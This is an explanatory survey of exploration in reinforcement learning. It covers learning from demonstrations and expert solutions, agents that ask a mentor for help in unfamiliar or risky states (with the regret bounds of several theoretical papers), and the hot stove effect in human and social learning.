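In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained with a human demonstration scored 74,500, beating the human partly by collecting more diamonds. It needed about 50 billion frames of practice, or roughly 26 years of continuous play. The demonstration removed most of the search for a route, but the agent still had to learn to play every part of it. The result was also fragile, as the average score fell to 10,000 when the previous action was repeated at random on a quarter of frames.

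### High scores without a human demonstration

Go-Explore, an algorithm that appeared soon afterwards, also uses saved states but needs no human player. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, describe the following steps:

1. The agent keeps an archive of the states it has reached and the best sequence of actions it has found for reaching each one. It groups similar-looking screens together, so that the archive stays manageable.
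2. It picks a state from the archive and restores the simulator to that state.
3. It takes random actions from there and adds anything new to the archive.
4. When the search is over, it trains a policy on its own best sequences, using a modified version of the backward method above.

An agent that explores at random throughout an episode usually makes a mistake before it gets back to the edge of what it knows. Go-Explore returns there first, then explores. In the lock, it could go straight back to state 12 and test the action it had not yet tried.

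Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge when it grouped states by appearance. When the researchers grouped states by room, position, level and keys held, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. An earlier version, described in *Go-Explore* (2019), had averaged 43,763 without this game-specific information and 666,474 with it.

| Study | What the agent received | Resets to chosen states | Score |
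|---|---|---|---|
| Hester and colleagues | Screens, actions and rewards from five human games | No | 4,638 |
| Aytar and colleagues | Videos without actions or rewards | No | 58,175 |
| Salimans and Chen | One human game with its saved states | Yes | 74,500 |
| Ecoffet and colleagues | No demonstration | Yes | 43,791 |
| Ecoffet and colleagues | No demonstration, but knowledge of which features matter | Yes | 1,731,645 |

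These scores don't give a fair ranking, because the tests added different amounts of randomness. Go-Explore's scores come from a test with randomly repeated actions. The agent that learned backwards from a human game scored 10,000 on that test, so a good search method did better without a demonstration than that agent did with one. The large savings in the other studies are relative to agents that explored poorly.

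Go-Explore had the advantage of being able to restore any state it had reached, whereas a rover at the bottom of a crater cannot reload its position from an hour earlier. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that needs no saved states because it returns to a state by following a learned policy. This version still explores by taking actions with unknown results, and if one leads into a trap, the agent cannot return to the states in its archive. A demonstration of a safe route is much more useful in that situation than in a game that restarts.

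### Learning beside an expert

In all the demonstration studies, designers chose what the agent should learn from and how. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether agents would learn from experts that merely shared their environment. The experts had no reason to teach. The learners received no reward for copying them and had no direct access to their actions or observations, only a partial view of their own surroundings.

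The task, Goal Cycle, takes place on a grid of 13 by 13 squares with three goal tiles that look alike. An agent earns a reward of 1 for the first goal it reaches and 1 for each later goal it visits in the right order, which it has to discover in each episode. It receives a penalty of 1.5 for visiting a goal out of order. Every agent's colour shifts from red to blue as it earns rewards and returns to red after a penalty, so a learner can see roughly how well the others are doing.

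After the first goal, an agent on its own has two goals to choose from. A random choice gives it 1 or −1.5 with equal probability, an average of −0.25. The choice also reveals the order, so an agent that remembers the result can earn 1 at every later goal. A beginner that hasn't learned to use this information loses an average of 0.25 per visit, so it learns to avoid the remaining goals. In the experiments, every agent trained alone stopped after one goal, for a total reward of at most 1.

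An expert nearby didn't help a standard learner, and the reason lies in how such a learner updates its policy. It changes its parameters θ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the action it took and $R_t$ is the discounted reward it received from then on. Suppose the learner has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it sees an expert open the door. If the learner itself earns nothing in that episode, every $R_t$ is 0 and so is the whole sum. Seeing the door open has no effect on its policy. This is the same difficulty that stops GRPO from learning when all its attempts fail. In Goal Cycle, a learner that stops after its first goal has an $R_t$ of 0 on every later step, including the steps on which it sees the experts complete the cycle.

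Ndousse and colleagues therefore gave the learner a second task, which was to predict its next view $s_{t+1}$ from its current view and action. Its average error over an episode of T steps is

$$J = \frac{1}{T} \sum_t \lvert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1} \rvert$$

where $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the prediction. An unexpected move by an expert increases this error even when the learner earns no reward. To reduce the error, the learner has to represent where the experts are likely to go. The predictor shares layers of the neural network with the policy, so the policy can use this information too. Nothing forces the learner to follow the experts, and it can learn to ignore one that leads it to a penalty.

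With the prediction task and experts present, most of the five training runs ended with a higher score than the experts, though some learned nothing useful. The successful learners waited while an expert found the right order and took any penalties, then followed that expert. They let another agent explore, as the observer did in the bandit studies. The prediction task did not help agents that trained alone, which still stopped after one goal. With less skilled experts, learners still did better than agents trained alone, but only one run in five beat the experts.

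### New environments and the role of the penalty

Ndousse and colleagues then moved the trained agents, without further training, to three new environments that each contained experts. One had four goals, which allow six orders instead of two. The other two, a 19-by-19 maze and a set of four rooms on a 17-by-17 grid, each had a single hidden goal.

| Agent | Result in the new environments |
|---|---|
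| Trained alone | Poor in all three |
| Trained to imitate expert recordings | Below the original three-goal experts in all three |
| Trained beside experts with the prediction task | Above both other groups in all three, and above the original experts with four goals and in the maze |

The study plots these scores but doesn't give their values, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Still, the ranking suggests that the successful agents had learned to use whichever experts were present. An imitator has learned only how to act in situations like those in its recordings, and its mistakes can take it further from those situations. The original experts had learned the three-goal task well but were repeatedly penalized when there were four goals.

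When the penalty for a wrong goal was 0 instead of 1.5, the agents didn't come to rely on experts. Their scores with four goals resembled those of the original experts. This is probably because a random choice between two goals then earned 0.5 on average, so an agent could make progress by trying goals itself and had little reason to wait for an expert. Observational learning in this task therefore required an expert's presence, a way for agents to learn from what they saw, and a reason for them to avoid exploring for themselves.

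Borsa, Munos and Piot (2017), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, had argued that ordinary reinforcement learning, perhaps with memory, could be enough for an agent to learn from a teacher. Their learner saw the teacher only through its effects on a shared environment and had no separate model of the teacher. Ndousse and colleagues point out that learners in that line of work beat solitary ones only when the expert had information hidden from them. If an expert knows where a hidden goal is, following the expert leads to a reward, so ordinary training can reinforce following. The standard learner failed in Goal Cycle, where the experts had more skill but no hidden information.

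An agent that learns beside experts can also become dependent on them. In one run by Ndousse and colleagues, the agent at first did well both with experts and alone. After about 500,000 episodes, it did worse alone because it had stopped exploring when there was no expert to follow. When they changed the training to 75% solo episodes, the agent kept its ability to use experts and did better alone than agents that had only trained alone. The evidence for this remedy comes from a single run.

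### Expert solutions for language models

A language model that fails every attempt at a problem faces the same lack of feedback, and researchers now address this with written solutions. LUFFY, the method in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025), mixes solutions from another source with the model's own attempts. In a GRPO group where all the model's attempts fail, a correct expert solution still gets a high score, so the model has something to learn from. Early in the paper's training run, the model mostly imitated the expert solutions, and its answers grew closer to them in length. Its own attempts gradually became more important, and its entropy stayed higher than in training without experts.

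An expert may write in a way the model almost never would, which makes the expert's solutions difficult to learn from. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) could not get LUFFY to train stably on hard problems with human-written solutions. Training the model to copy complete solutions before reinforcement learning also worked badly. With long training, the model memorised the solutions, which left little variety for later exploration. Short training left it unable to write reliably in either its own style or the human's.

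Their own method uses only the beginning of a solution, and never trains the model to reproduce it:

1. They collect problems that the base model, which has 4 billion parameters, fails in all 128 attempts.
2. For each problem, they give the model openings of different lengths from a correct solution and keep the shortest one from which it succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random opening that covers less than a quarter of the solution.
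3. They create a second version of the problem that includes this opening and an instruction to continue from it.
4. They run reinforcement learning on equal numbers of problems with and without the opening, and reward only correct final answers.

The next table shows the percentage of problems the model solved without help. It was tested on 256 hard problems it had trained on, and separately on two mathematics competitions, the 2025 AIME and the 2025 HMMT.

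| Training | Hard, pass@1 | Hard, pass@16 | AIME, pass@1 | HMMT, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.57 | 7.42 | 48.13 | 29.06 |
| Hard problems | 13.55 | 32.89 | 49.58 | 31.04 |
| Hard problems with openings | 15.50 | 42.53 | 53.12 | 37.81 |
| Hard and about 1,000 easy problems | 2.24 | 25.12 | 61.88 | 37.03 |
| The same, with openings | 13.98 | 36.42 | 62.01 | 40.45 |

The measured gain depends on the baseline here too. Openings raised pass@1 on the hard problems by 2 points when training used only those problems, and by nearly 12 when easy problems were added, mainly because the version without openings did so badly. Qu and colleagues attribute its poor performance to interference, in which the model improves on problems it can already solve at the expense of those it can't. On the competitions, the gains range from 0.1 to 6.8 points, with the smallest on AIME, where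 easy problems had already helped most. The results come from one small model, so they don't show how much a larger model would gain.

The base model also solved 7.42% of the hard problems within 16 attempts, even though it had failed each of them 128 times during selection. So some were very hard for it but not impossible, and ordinary training could make progress on them.

### When the help is removed

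The gains in the table remain when the openings are removed, though the method does not guarantee this. In the lock, an opening would place the agent in state 11, with the first ten actions already done. Random exploration would then have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the last ten in each episode. Once the agent knows those, it has the same chance of finding the first ten from the start. The two stages therefore take about 2,048 episodes instead of 1,048,576, but the agent must still get through the first half without help.

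Qu and colleagues think a language model can shorten this remaining search by going back over earlier steps. When it continues from an opening, it often restates or checks the work so far, and so practises reasoning that it might also reach from the bare problem. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to any part of the opening. At 32 attempts per problem, the model then solved more problems with openings but did worse without them. An agent can thus get better at using help while learning less that it can use alone, much like the Goal Cycle agent that trained only in company.

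The solutions can also come from the learner's own past search, as in Go-Explore. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes openings from correct solutions that the base model found in earlier sampling, and also trains on problems with and without them. This works only for problems the model has solved at least once, whereas a human solution can help with problems it has never solved. Even with a human solution, the model must be able to finish from where the opening stops. Qu and colleagues expect that some problems require knowledge the model lacks altogether, and that a partial solution may not be enough for those.

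## Asking a mentor for help in unfamiliar states

Qu and colleagues gave the language models they trained the opening of a solution, whether or not that was where the models needed help. An agent can instead act alone where it has reason to be confident and ask a mentor everywhere else. A mentor is an agent that, when asked, shows or takes the action it would choose in the current state. It can be a person, such as a surgeon supervising a surgical robot, or another program.

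An agent that can ask a mentor for help, unlike one that only observes, chooses which state the mentor explains. A recording of a rover's safe route doesn't cover the ground beside it, so a rover that slides off the route has no example to follow. If it has a mentor, it can stop and ask what to do from there. In a version of the lock where a wrong action destroys the agent, the agent can ask once in each of the 20 states, open the lock in its first episode and need no help afterwards.

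Each question takes up the mentor's time, so the agent needs to know when an answer is worth that time. In the lever example with 1,000 pulls, an answer from a mentor that knows what the untried lever does is worth as much as watching another agent pull it. The agent should therefore ask if the penalty for taking the mentor's time is less than 25.4 when the trap probability is 0.05, or less than 50 when it is 0.3. With only ten pulls, the limit is 0.5 for both probabilities.

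An agent that asks its mentor for help on every step is as safe as the mentor but never learns to act alone. Researchers therefore look for rules under which the agent's performance approaches or exceeds the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

### Delegating until an action is known to be safe

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies an agent that can hand over any step to a mentor. The agent then sees the mentor's action and the next state. It starts with N hypotheses, one of which is true, and each specifies the transition probabilities and the mentor's policy. There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent knows the reward in every state.

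The mentor has to meet two conditions in every state. It never takes an action that reduces the reward attainable in the long run, so it never enters a trap. It also takes a best long-run action with a probability greater than some number ε. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It begins by treating all N hypotheses as equally likely and divides time into intervals.
2. At the start of each interval, it draws one hypothesis according to the current probabilities, as in Thompson sampling, and works out the best policy under that hypothesis.
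3. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still considers possible. If the mentor might take the action under all of them, the agent takes it. If the mentor would never take it under even one of them, the agent hands over the step.
4. It updates the probabilities with what it has seen and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. If it drops the hypothesis it was following, it takes only actions that pass the check, or hands over, until the next interval.

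Suppose a machine has the known lever and two untried ones, A and B. One of the untried levers always gives 1, and the other jams the machine permanently. The mentor never pulls the jamming lever but chooses between the known lever and the good one with equal probability, so it averages 0.75 per pull. The agent samples the hypothesis that A is good, under which it would pull A. Under the other hypothesis the mentor would never pull A, so the agent lets the mentor act instead. Half the time, the mentor pulls the known lever, which reveals nothing, and the agent defers again. Otherwise, the mentor pulls the good lever, which shows the agent which one it is. This takes two steps on average, and the agent then pulls the good lever every time. Its expected total over 1,000 pulls is 999.5, compared with 750 for the mentor.

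The agent can surpass the mentor because it treats the mentor's choices only as evidence of which actions are safe, and uses its own knowledge of the rewards to choose among the safe actions. So handing every step to the mentor would not be enough. Kosoy points out that in a bandit, where every action is safe, even a mentor that acts at random meets both conditions.

The value of ε matters a great deal. If the mentor pulled the good lever only once in 100 pulls, the agent would hand over to the mentor 100 times on average and lose 49.5 while waiting. If the mentor always pulled the known lever, handing over would be safe, but the agent would never learn which of the other two was the trap.

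The agent eventually stops delegating because it has only a limited amount to learn. It delegates when the hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so the mentor's action is informative. Kosoy shows that each delegation yields, on average, information at least proportional to ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most a constant times ln N/(ηε). The agent wrongly drops the true hypothesis with a probability of at most η(N − 1), and its safety check may then approve a trap. If the designers divide the threshold η by ten, the limit on this probability becomes ten times smaller, but the limit on delegations becomes ten times larger.

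Let H be 1/(1 − γ), the total weight of all future rewards. If the designers tune η and the interval length to H, regret against the best policy grows no faster than $H^{3/4}$, and the number of delegations grows no faster than roughly $H^{1/4}$. Raising H from 10,000 to 100 million multiplies the first bound by 1,000 and the second by only 10. Both bounds also grow as $N^{1.5}$, ignoring logarithms, where N is the number of hypotheses. Having 100 times as many hypotheses makes the bounds 1,000 times larger, so they are of little use for environments that take a very long list of hypotheses to describe.

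A real mentor may also fail to meet the conditions in some states. The agent takes only actions that the mentor might take, so as long as it has not dropped the true hypothesis, it reaches only states that the mentor could reach. But it may spend most of its time in states the mentor seldom sees. A driver who takes a mountain road once a year is a worse guide to it than to the daily commute, and an agent that learns that the mountain road is faster will need help there. Kosoy argues for asking people because someone already has the necessary knowledge for any task a person can do, and this knowledge is often too intuitive to write down. That argument is weaker for situations that people rarely face.

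### Asking in proportion to what there is to learn

Cohen and colleagues, who proved that agents that become optimal in every computable environment end up destroyed or incapacitated, propose an agent called Mentee with a more modest goal. Mentee aims to do at least as well as its mentor. It keeps a probability for each computable environment and for each policy the mentor might have. When it acts alone, it follows the policy with the highest expected reward. It leaves all deliberate exploration to the mentor, to whom it defers with probability

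$$\beta = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)} \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\lambda}{m} V_{m,k}\right\}$$

Here $V_{m,k}$ is the expected information gain from m steps under the mentor's control, as Mentee estimated it k steps ago, and λ is a constant the designers choose. Information gain measures how far the probabilities would shift. The weights $1/(m^2(m+1))$ add up to 1, so β is never more than 1. The sum includes recent estimates so that Mentee has a chance of leaving the mentor in charge for m steps in a row, because some facts can be learned only over several consecutive steps. In a bandit, the expected gain from one more pull of an arm falls roughly as 1/n after n pulls, so Mentee would seldom defer once it knew the arms well.

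Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, β approaches 0 and the value of Mentee's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among those Mentee considers, that Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, and that rewards beyond some fixed distance into the future carry little weight. If β kept returning to some level above 0, Mentee would keep expecting to learn something substantial and would often hand control to the mentor for long enough to learn it. It would then gain infinite information, which is impossible when its initial uncertainty is finite. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict the results of acting as the mentor would. It will then choose another policy only if it expects at least as much reward from it.

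The guarantee includes no bound on how soon any of this happens. It also compares Mentee with how the mentor would do from Mentee's current position, so an agent at the bottom of a crater only has to do as well as the mentor would there. Cohen and colleagues accept that Mentee may not be safe overall. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but it may generalize badly and destroy itself when it acts alone.

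A mentor could prevent some of these accidents by watching constantly and blocking dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues would prefer this to Mentee wherever the mentor can recognise danger as it arises. But they believe that in complex environments a mentor may avoid a deadly sequence of actions only because the sequence is complicated and unfamiliar, so the mentor might not recognise the danger if an agent began it.

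They tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps and earned more on average than the mentor. It also outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

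The mentor was easy to beat, since an agent only had to find a dispenser and keep going back to it. The test also avoided the hardest part of the method, weighing every computable environment, which is infeasible in practice. Mentee instead considered only four possible contents for each square: nothing, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. It assumed that in each square the mentor chose at random from a set of directions fixed for that square. This allows $15^{100}$ mentor policies, but Mentee could work out the probabilities one square at a time. Real settings such as a street or an operating theatre are harder to divide into parts that can be handled separately.

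### When a few questions are not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, wanted a rule that does not need such probabilities. In their model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent learns about these chances only by asking a mentor. Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps safely minus the agent's. They first proved that, without further assumptions, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero. In that worst case, the mentor is certain to be safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

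Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other has a risk of death that rises from 0 at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in its middle, averaging 1 in 40,000. A mentor's answer about one section gives no information about the rest. An agent that has asked about 1,000 sections must guess in the other 9,000, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. Over a million steps, it takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of surviving them all is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 0.001%.

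The problem is difficult because the mentor's policy follows no pattern. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. They measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of rules "turn back if the gap is narrower than w metres", with one rule for each value of w, has a VC dimension of 1. For a single gap, w can be chosen to give either answer, but no value of w gives "turn back" for a wide gap and "go through" for a narrower one. In the example with sections, the VC dimension is 10,000. The assumption also requires some randomness in which situations arise. If an adversary can pick each situation exactly, a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, has to be finite.

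They also assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly right in similar ones. If $\mu(s, a)$ is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in state s, and π is the mentor's policy, then

$$\lvert \mu(s, \pi(s)) - \mu(s, \pi(s')) \rvert \le L \lVert s - s' \rVert$$

The agent can therefore apply what it learned in s′ to s without knowing L, and the extra risk is at most L times the distance between the two states.

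### Asking when no known state is close

Plaut and colleagues later extended this approach from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with traps and infinitely many states. At each step the agent does the following:

1. A default algorithm proposes an action, based on what the mentor has done so far.
2. The agent looks up the states where it asked because they were unfamiliar and the mentor took that same action. It measures the distance to the nearest one.
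3. If the distance is greater than a threshold ε, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and stores the state and the action.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It still asks with a small probability, so that the default algorithm keeps learning.

Suppose that the mentor has gone through a gap of 1 metre and turned back at one of 0.6 metres, and that ε is 0.1. At a gap of 1.05 metres, the agent follows a proposal to go through. At 0.8 metres, it asks the mentor, whatever the proposal is. At 0.65 metres, it follows a proposal to turn back, but if the proposal is to go through, it asks the mentor, because the nearest gap that the mentor went through was 0.35 metres wider.

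To prove that this works, Plaut and colleagues link four learning problems with three reductions. Each reduction turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. The figures below assume a million steps, states described by one number, and L = 1, and ignore logarithms and other constants.

1. The easiest problem is to predict the mentor's action when the mentor reveals it after every step. The first reduction turns a method for this into one that asks at random on 31,623 of the million steps. It receives about 1/32 as much feedback, so the limit on its mistakes rises by a factor of about 32, to about 32 mistakes.
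2. The second reduction adds the distance rule, with ε = 0.001. A mistake can now happen only near a state where the mentor took the same action, so it adds a risk of at most 0.001. The total added risk is at most 32 × 0.001, or about 3.2%.
3. The third reduction treats any departure from the mentor's likely course as the catastrophe to avoid. Such a departure has a total probability of about 3.2% at most, and the agent cannot lose more than 1 per step afterwards. Its regret against the mentor is therefore at most about 3.2% of a million, or 31,623.

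The third reduction works because regret has two parts. The agent can lose reward by reaching worse states than the mentor would have, or by taking worse actions in the states it reaches. A rule that limits the total risk for every definition of catastrophe also limits both losses. Because the mentor and the agent start from the same state, this regret includes all the reward the agent loses by falling into a trap early.

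### What each added dimension costs

The theorem is that regret against the mentor and the number of questions both grow no faster than

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

ignoring logarithms and constants, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The exponent is below 1, so the average regret per step and the share of steps with questions both approach zero. For n = 1 it is 3/4, and for n = 10 it is 21/22, or about 0.955.

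| Dimensions | Exponent | Bound for a million steps | Steps before the bound falls to 10% of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 31,623 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 21/22 | about 534,000 | $10^{22}$ |

Over a million steps in ten dimensions, the theorem allows the agent to ask on more than half of the steps and still lose more than half of the reward. Halving that share would take about four million times as many steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that for large n the bound is only barely better than growth in proportion to T, because the agent has to ask throughout the space of possible states, and the number of small regions in that space multiplies with each dimension. They suggest starting the agent with recorded examples so that it doesn't have to ask throughout the space. They also note that Ortner and Ryabko (2012) obtained the same exponent for infinitely many states when every error is recoverable.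 The slow rate therefore seems to come from learning by similarity rather than from traps.

The designers can also reduce the risk of catastrophe by letting the agent ask more questions. With one dimension and a million steps, the bounds in the 2024 paper allow about 100,000 questions and an added risk of 1%, compared with 31,623 questions and 3.2% for the later algorithm.

The distance measure is a more serious practical problem. If the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 millimetres, an agent that compares only sizes will wrongly treat spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres alike. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the state would place these two spots far apart, and that the agent needs only the distance to the nearest known state, not the description. But whoever supplies the distances must already know that 3 millimetres matters, much as the designers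 of the safe rover had to know how sharply the ground could change. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, which remains an open problem.

Plaut and colleagues reject Bayesian methods partly because the probabilities are hard to compute, but their own algorithm has a similar weakness. Its default part keeps a weight for each policy in a finite set that approximates the mentor's policy class. The set may need up to $(41T)^d$ policies, by a bound in the 2024 paper, where T is the number of steps and d is the VC dimension. For a million steps and d = 10, that is about $10^{76}$ policies. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

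Low regret against a reckless mentor is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that crashes as often as its mentor has no regret. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues answer that dangerous applications should have a mentor that is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

| | Kosoy | Mentee, by Cohen and colleagues | Plaut and colleagues, later paper |
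|---|---|---|---|
| States | Finite number, with a finite list of hypotheses | Any computable environment | Infinite number, with a measure of distance |
| Mentor | Avoids traps and sometimes takes a best action, in every state | Any policy that Mentee considers possible; must be safe for exploration to be safe | Any policy from a learnable class, with similar states calling for similar actions |
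| Guarantee | Regret against the best policy grows as $H^{3/4}$ | Eventually does at least as well as the mentor from its current situation | Regret against the mentor grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
| Questions | Grow as $H^{1/4}$ | Probability of asking falls to zero at an unknown rate | Grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
| Main difficulty | Bounds grow as $N^{1.5}$ | Probabilities over a vast set of environments | Many dimensions and an accurate distance measure |

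### Trained agents that decide when to ask

Engineers can also train an agent to decide when to ask. Without such training, even capable language models often fail to detect that they need help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that an agent needs and lets it ask questions. Frontier models passed 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for it. Typically, the agents that failed asked nothing and gave a plausible but wrong answer.

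The benchmark scores an agent's questions by precision (the share that were needed) and recall (the share of the missing information that the agent asked about). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. An agent that asks 100 questions to get all ten missing facts has a recall of 100% but a precision of 10%, so its F1 score is only 0.18. Training a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on this score, improved its questions and its task results, and the gains carried over to other kinds of task.

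A simpler rule is to ask after repeated failure. The agent in *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) counts a failure whenever part of its task takes too many steps, and asks an expert after more than three failures in a row, a limit chosen to balance success against the burden on the expert. The rule suits tasks where a failure only wastes time. If each failed attempt had a 5% chance of ending all further reward, the chance of this happening within four attempts, before the agent asked for help, would be about 19%.

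Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a tunnel-exploring robot to request help only when a person is likely to help. All three algorithms above assume that the mentor's actions are useful, but a remote operator may misread the situation or be busy. The robot learned from 134 recorded episodes. A request earned a reward of 6 to 11 if the operator's help led the robot to new ground, and −1 if it did not. If nobody answered, the request earned −1 when the robot made progress anyway and +1 when it stayed stuck.

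Jiang and colleagues compared this robot with one that asked for help whenever it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored no new area in 10. They report that the trained robot explored more efficiently, with fewer unnecessary requests and less work for the operator. It helped novice operators most and did not hinder experts. The robot was rewarded for exploration progress, so the results are more relevant to getting a stuck robot moving than to preventing a fatal first mistake.

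These agents learned from examples of help or from rewards for asking. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) studied an agent that masters its training tasks alone and meets an expert only when it faces unfamiliar ones. At each step, the agent decides whether to act or let the expert take control. Each step under the expert's control reduces the agent's reward by α times the expert's average reward per step, where α is between 0 and 1. An agent that always gives the expert control therefore receives a net reward of about zero when α is 1.

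Designers have to choose a rule for when the agent should hand control to the expert, without seeing the expert or the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues simulated both. They trained a weak version of the agent on only a few of the training tasks, had the fully trained agent act as the expert, and kept the rule that worked best for this pair. They compared 23 methods for producing such rules in 19 environments, testing more than 2,600 rules. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a near-optimal rule found by training directly on the new tasks with the real expert. They attribute the gap to the simplicity of the rules the methods could produce, not to using the simulation to choose among them.

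## Bad first experiences, and whether watching others corrects them

The agents in the last section asked for help when they were uncertain or kept failing. A learner that avoids an option after one bad result may not ask for help, because it already has an opinion about the option and no longer fails with it once it stops choosing it. If that opinion is wrong, seeing others choose the option might give the learner a reason to reconsider.

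### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Learners repeat what has gone well and drop what has gone badly, so they stop gathering evidence about an option once it looks poor. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, points out that they therefore correct their overestimates, because they try those options again, but not their underestimates. For example, a diner who underrates a restaurant stays away and doesn't find out that it is better than they thought.

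The cat could sit on a cold lid any day, and doing so would begin to correct its belief. The belief persists because the cat avoids the experience that would change it. Psychologists often call such a belief a "learning trap", even though the learner is free to try again.

### Abandoning the better option

Suppose a risky option gives a reward of 3 or 0 with equal probability, and a safe option always gives 1. The risky option is better, with an average reward of 1.5. A learner tries each option once and then always chooses the one with the higher average so far, staying with the risky option if the averages are equal.

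1. With probability 1/2, the first risky try pays 0. The learner never tries the option again.
2. With probability 1/2, it pays 3 and the learner continues. Three zeros in a row would then lower the average to 0.75, and the learner would give up. This sequence has a probability of 1/16, which brings the total to about 56%.
3. To include every later sequence, compare the risky option's total with what the safe option would have paid. Each 3 puts the learner 2 units further ahead, and each 0 puts it 1 unit further behind. It gives up as soon as it is behind.
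4. Let x be the probability of ever dropping one unit below the present position. A first try of 0 does this at once. After a first try of 3, the learner has to drop three units, one at a time, so

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}x^3$$

The solution below 1 is $(\sqrt{5} - 1)/2$, or about 0.618. The learner abandons the better option about 62% of the time, after which it loses an average of 0.5 on every step.

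Each result is a fair sample, but the learners end up too pessimistic on average. After one try, the average estimate across many such learners is the correct 1.5. Only the half that got 3 try again, and their average falls to 2.25. The other half keep their estimate of 0, which brings the overall average down to 1.125. Denrell extends the argument to learners that sample a poor-looking option less instead of abandoning it. If learners take one more sample after a 0 and three more after a 3, the average estimate is about 1.31, which is still too low.

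Bad first experiences create the strongest bias against options with widely varying results, because these options produce very bad first results more often than steady options with the same average. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* applies this to people who start companies. A founder who suffers a devastating loss may go back to paid employment and never find out how later ventures would have gone. Denrell and March find the same bias against novel options.

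A learner can protect itself by judging more slowly. If it tries the risky option ten times before comparing averages, its chance of rejecting the option at that point is about 17%. But if the option always gives a reward of 0, the learner loses 10 units of reward over ten tries instead of 1 over a single try. Denrell and March describe a general tradeoff in which slow or imprecise learning makes people more willing to try risky and new things, but also more likely to persist with bad ones.

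### Seeing how many others take the risk

Other people can reduce the bias without making the learner slower. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of research on the subject, notes that friends and employers lead people into activities they would otherwise have avoided. Simply seeing others' choices may have a similar effect. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, model a person who partly copies a group. The person chooses the risky option with probability

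$$P_r = (1 - \sigma)\,A_r + \sigma\,\frac{N_r^{\theta}}{N_r^{\theta} + N_s^{\theta}}$$

Here $A_r$ is the probability based on the person's own experience, and $N_r$ and $N_s$ are the numbers of people who last chose the risky and safe options. The copying weight σ sets how much the group influences the person's choice, and θ sets how strongly the person favours the majority.

Suppose a disappointed person would choose the risky option only 5% of the time, and three people in a group of ten have just chosen it. With σ at 0.25 and θ at 1, the probability rises to 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.3, or about 11%. It rises even though most of the group chose the safe option, because the 30% who took the risk is still more than the person's own 5%. Some of those who return to the risky option get a large payoff and stay, which makes the option more popular still. If θ is 4, however, the three risk-takers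 get very little weight, and the probability falls from 5% to about 4.6%.

Toyokawa and Gaissmaier tested this online with 585 people, of whom 185 worked alone and 400 in groups of two to eight. Each person made 70 choices, earning points that determined a bonus. Group members saw how many people had picked each option in the previous round, but not what those people had earned. In the simplest task, the safe option paid about 150 points. The risky option averaged 200, but it paid 550 points 30% of the time and only 50 otherwise, so a first try of it was disappointing 70% of the time. Two other tasks offered four options, and in a fourth task the risky option was worse than the safe one.

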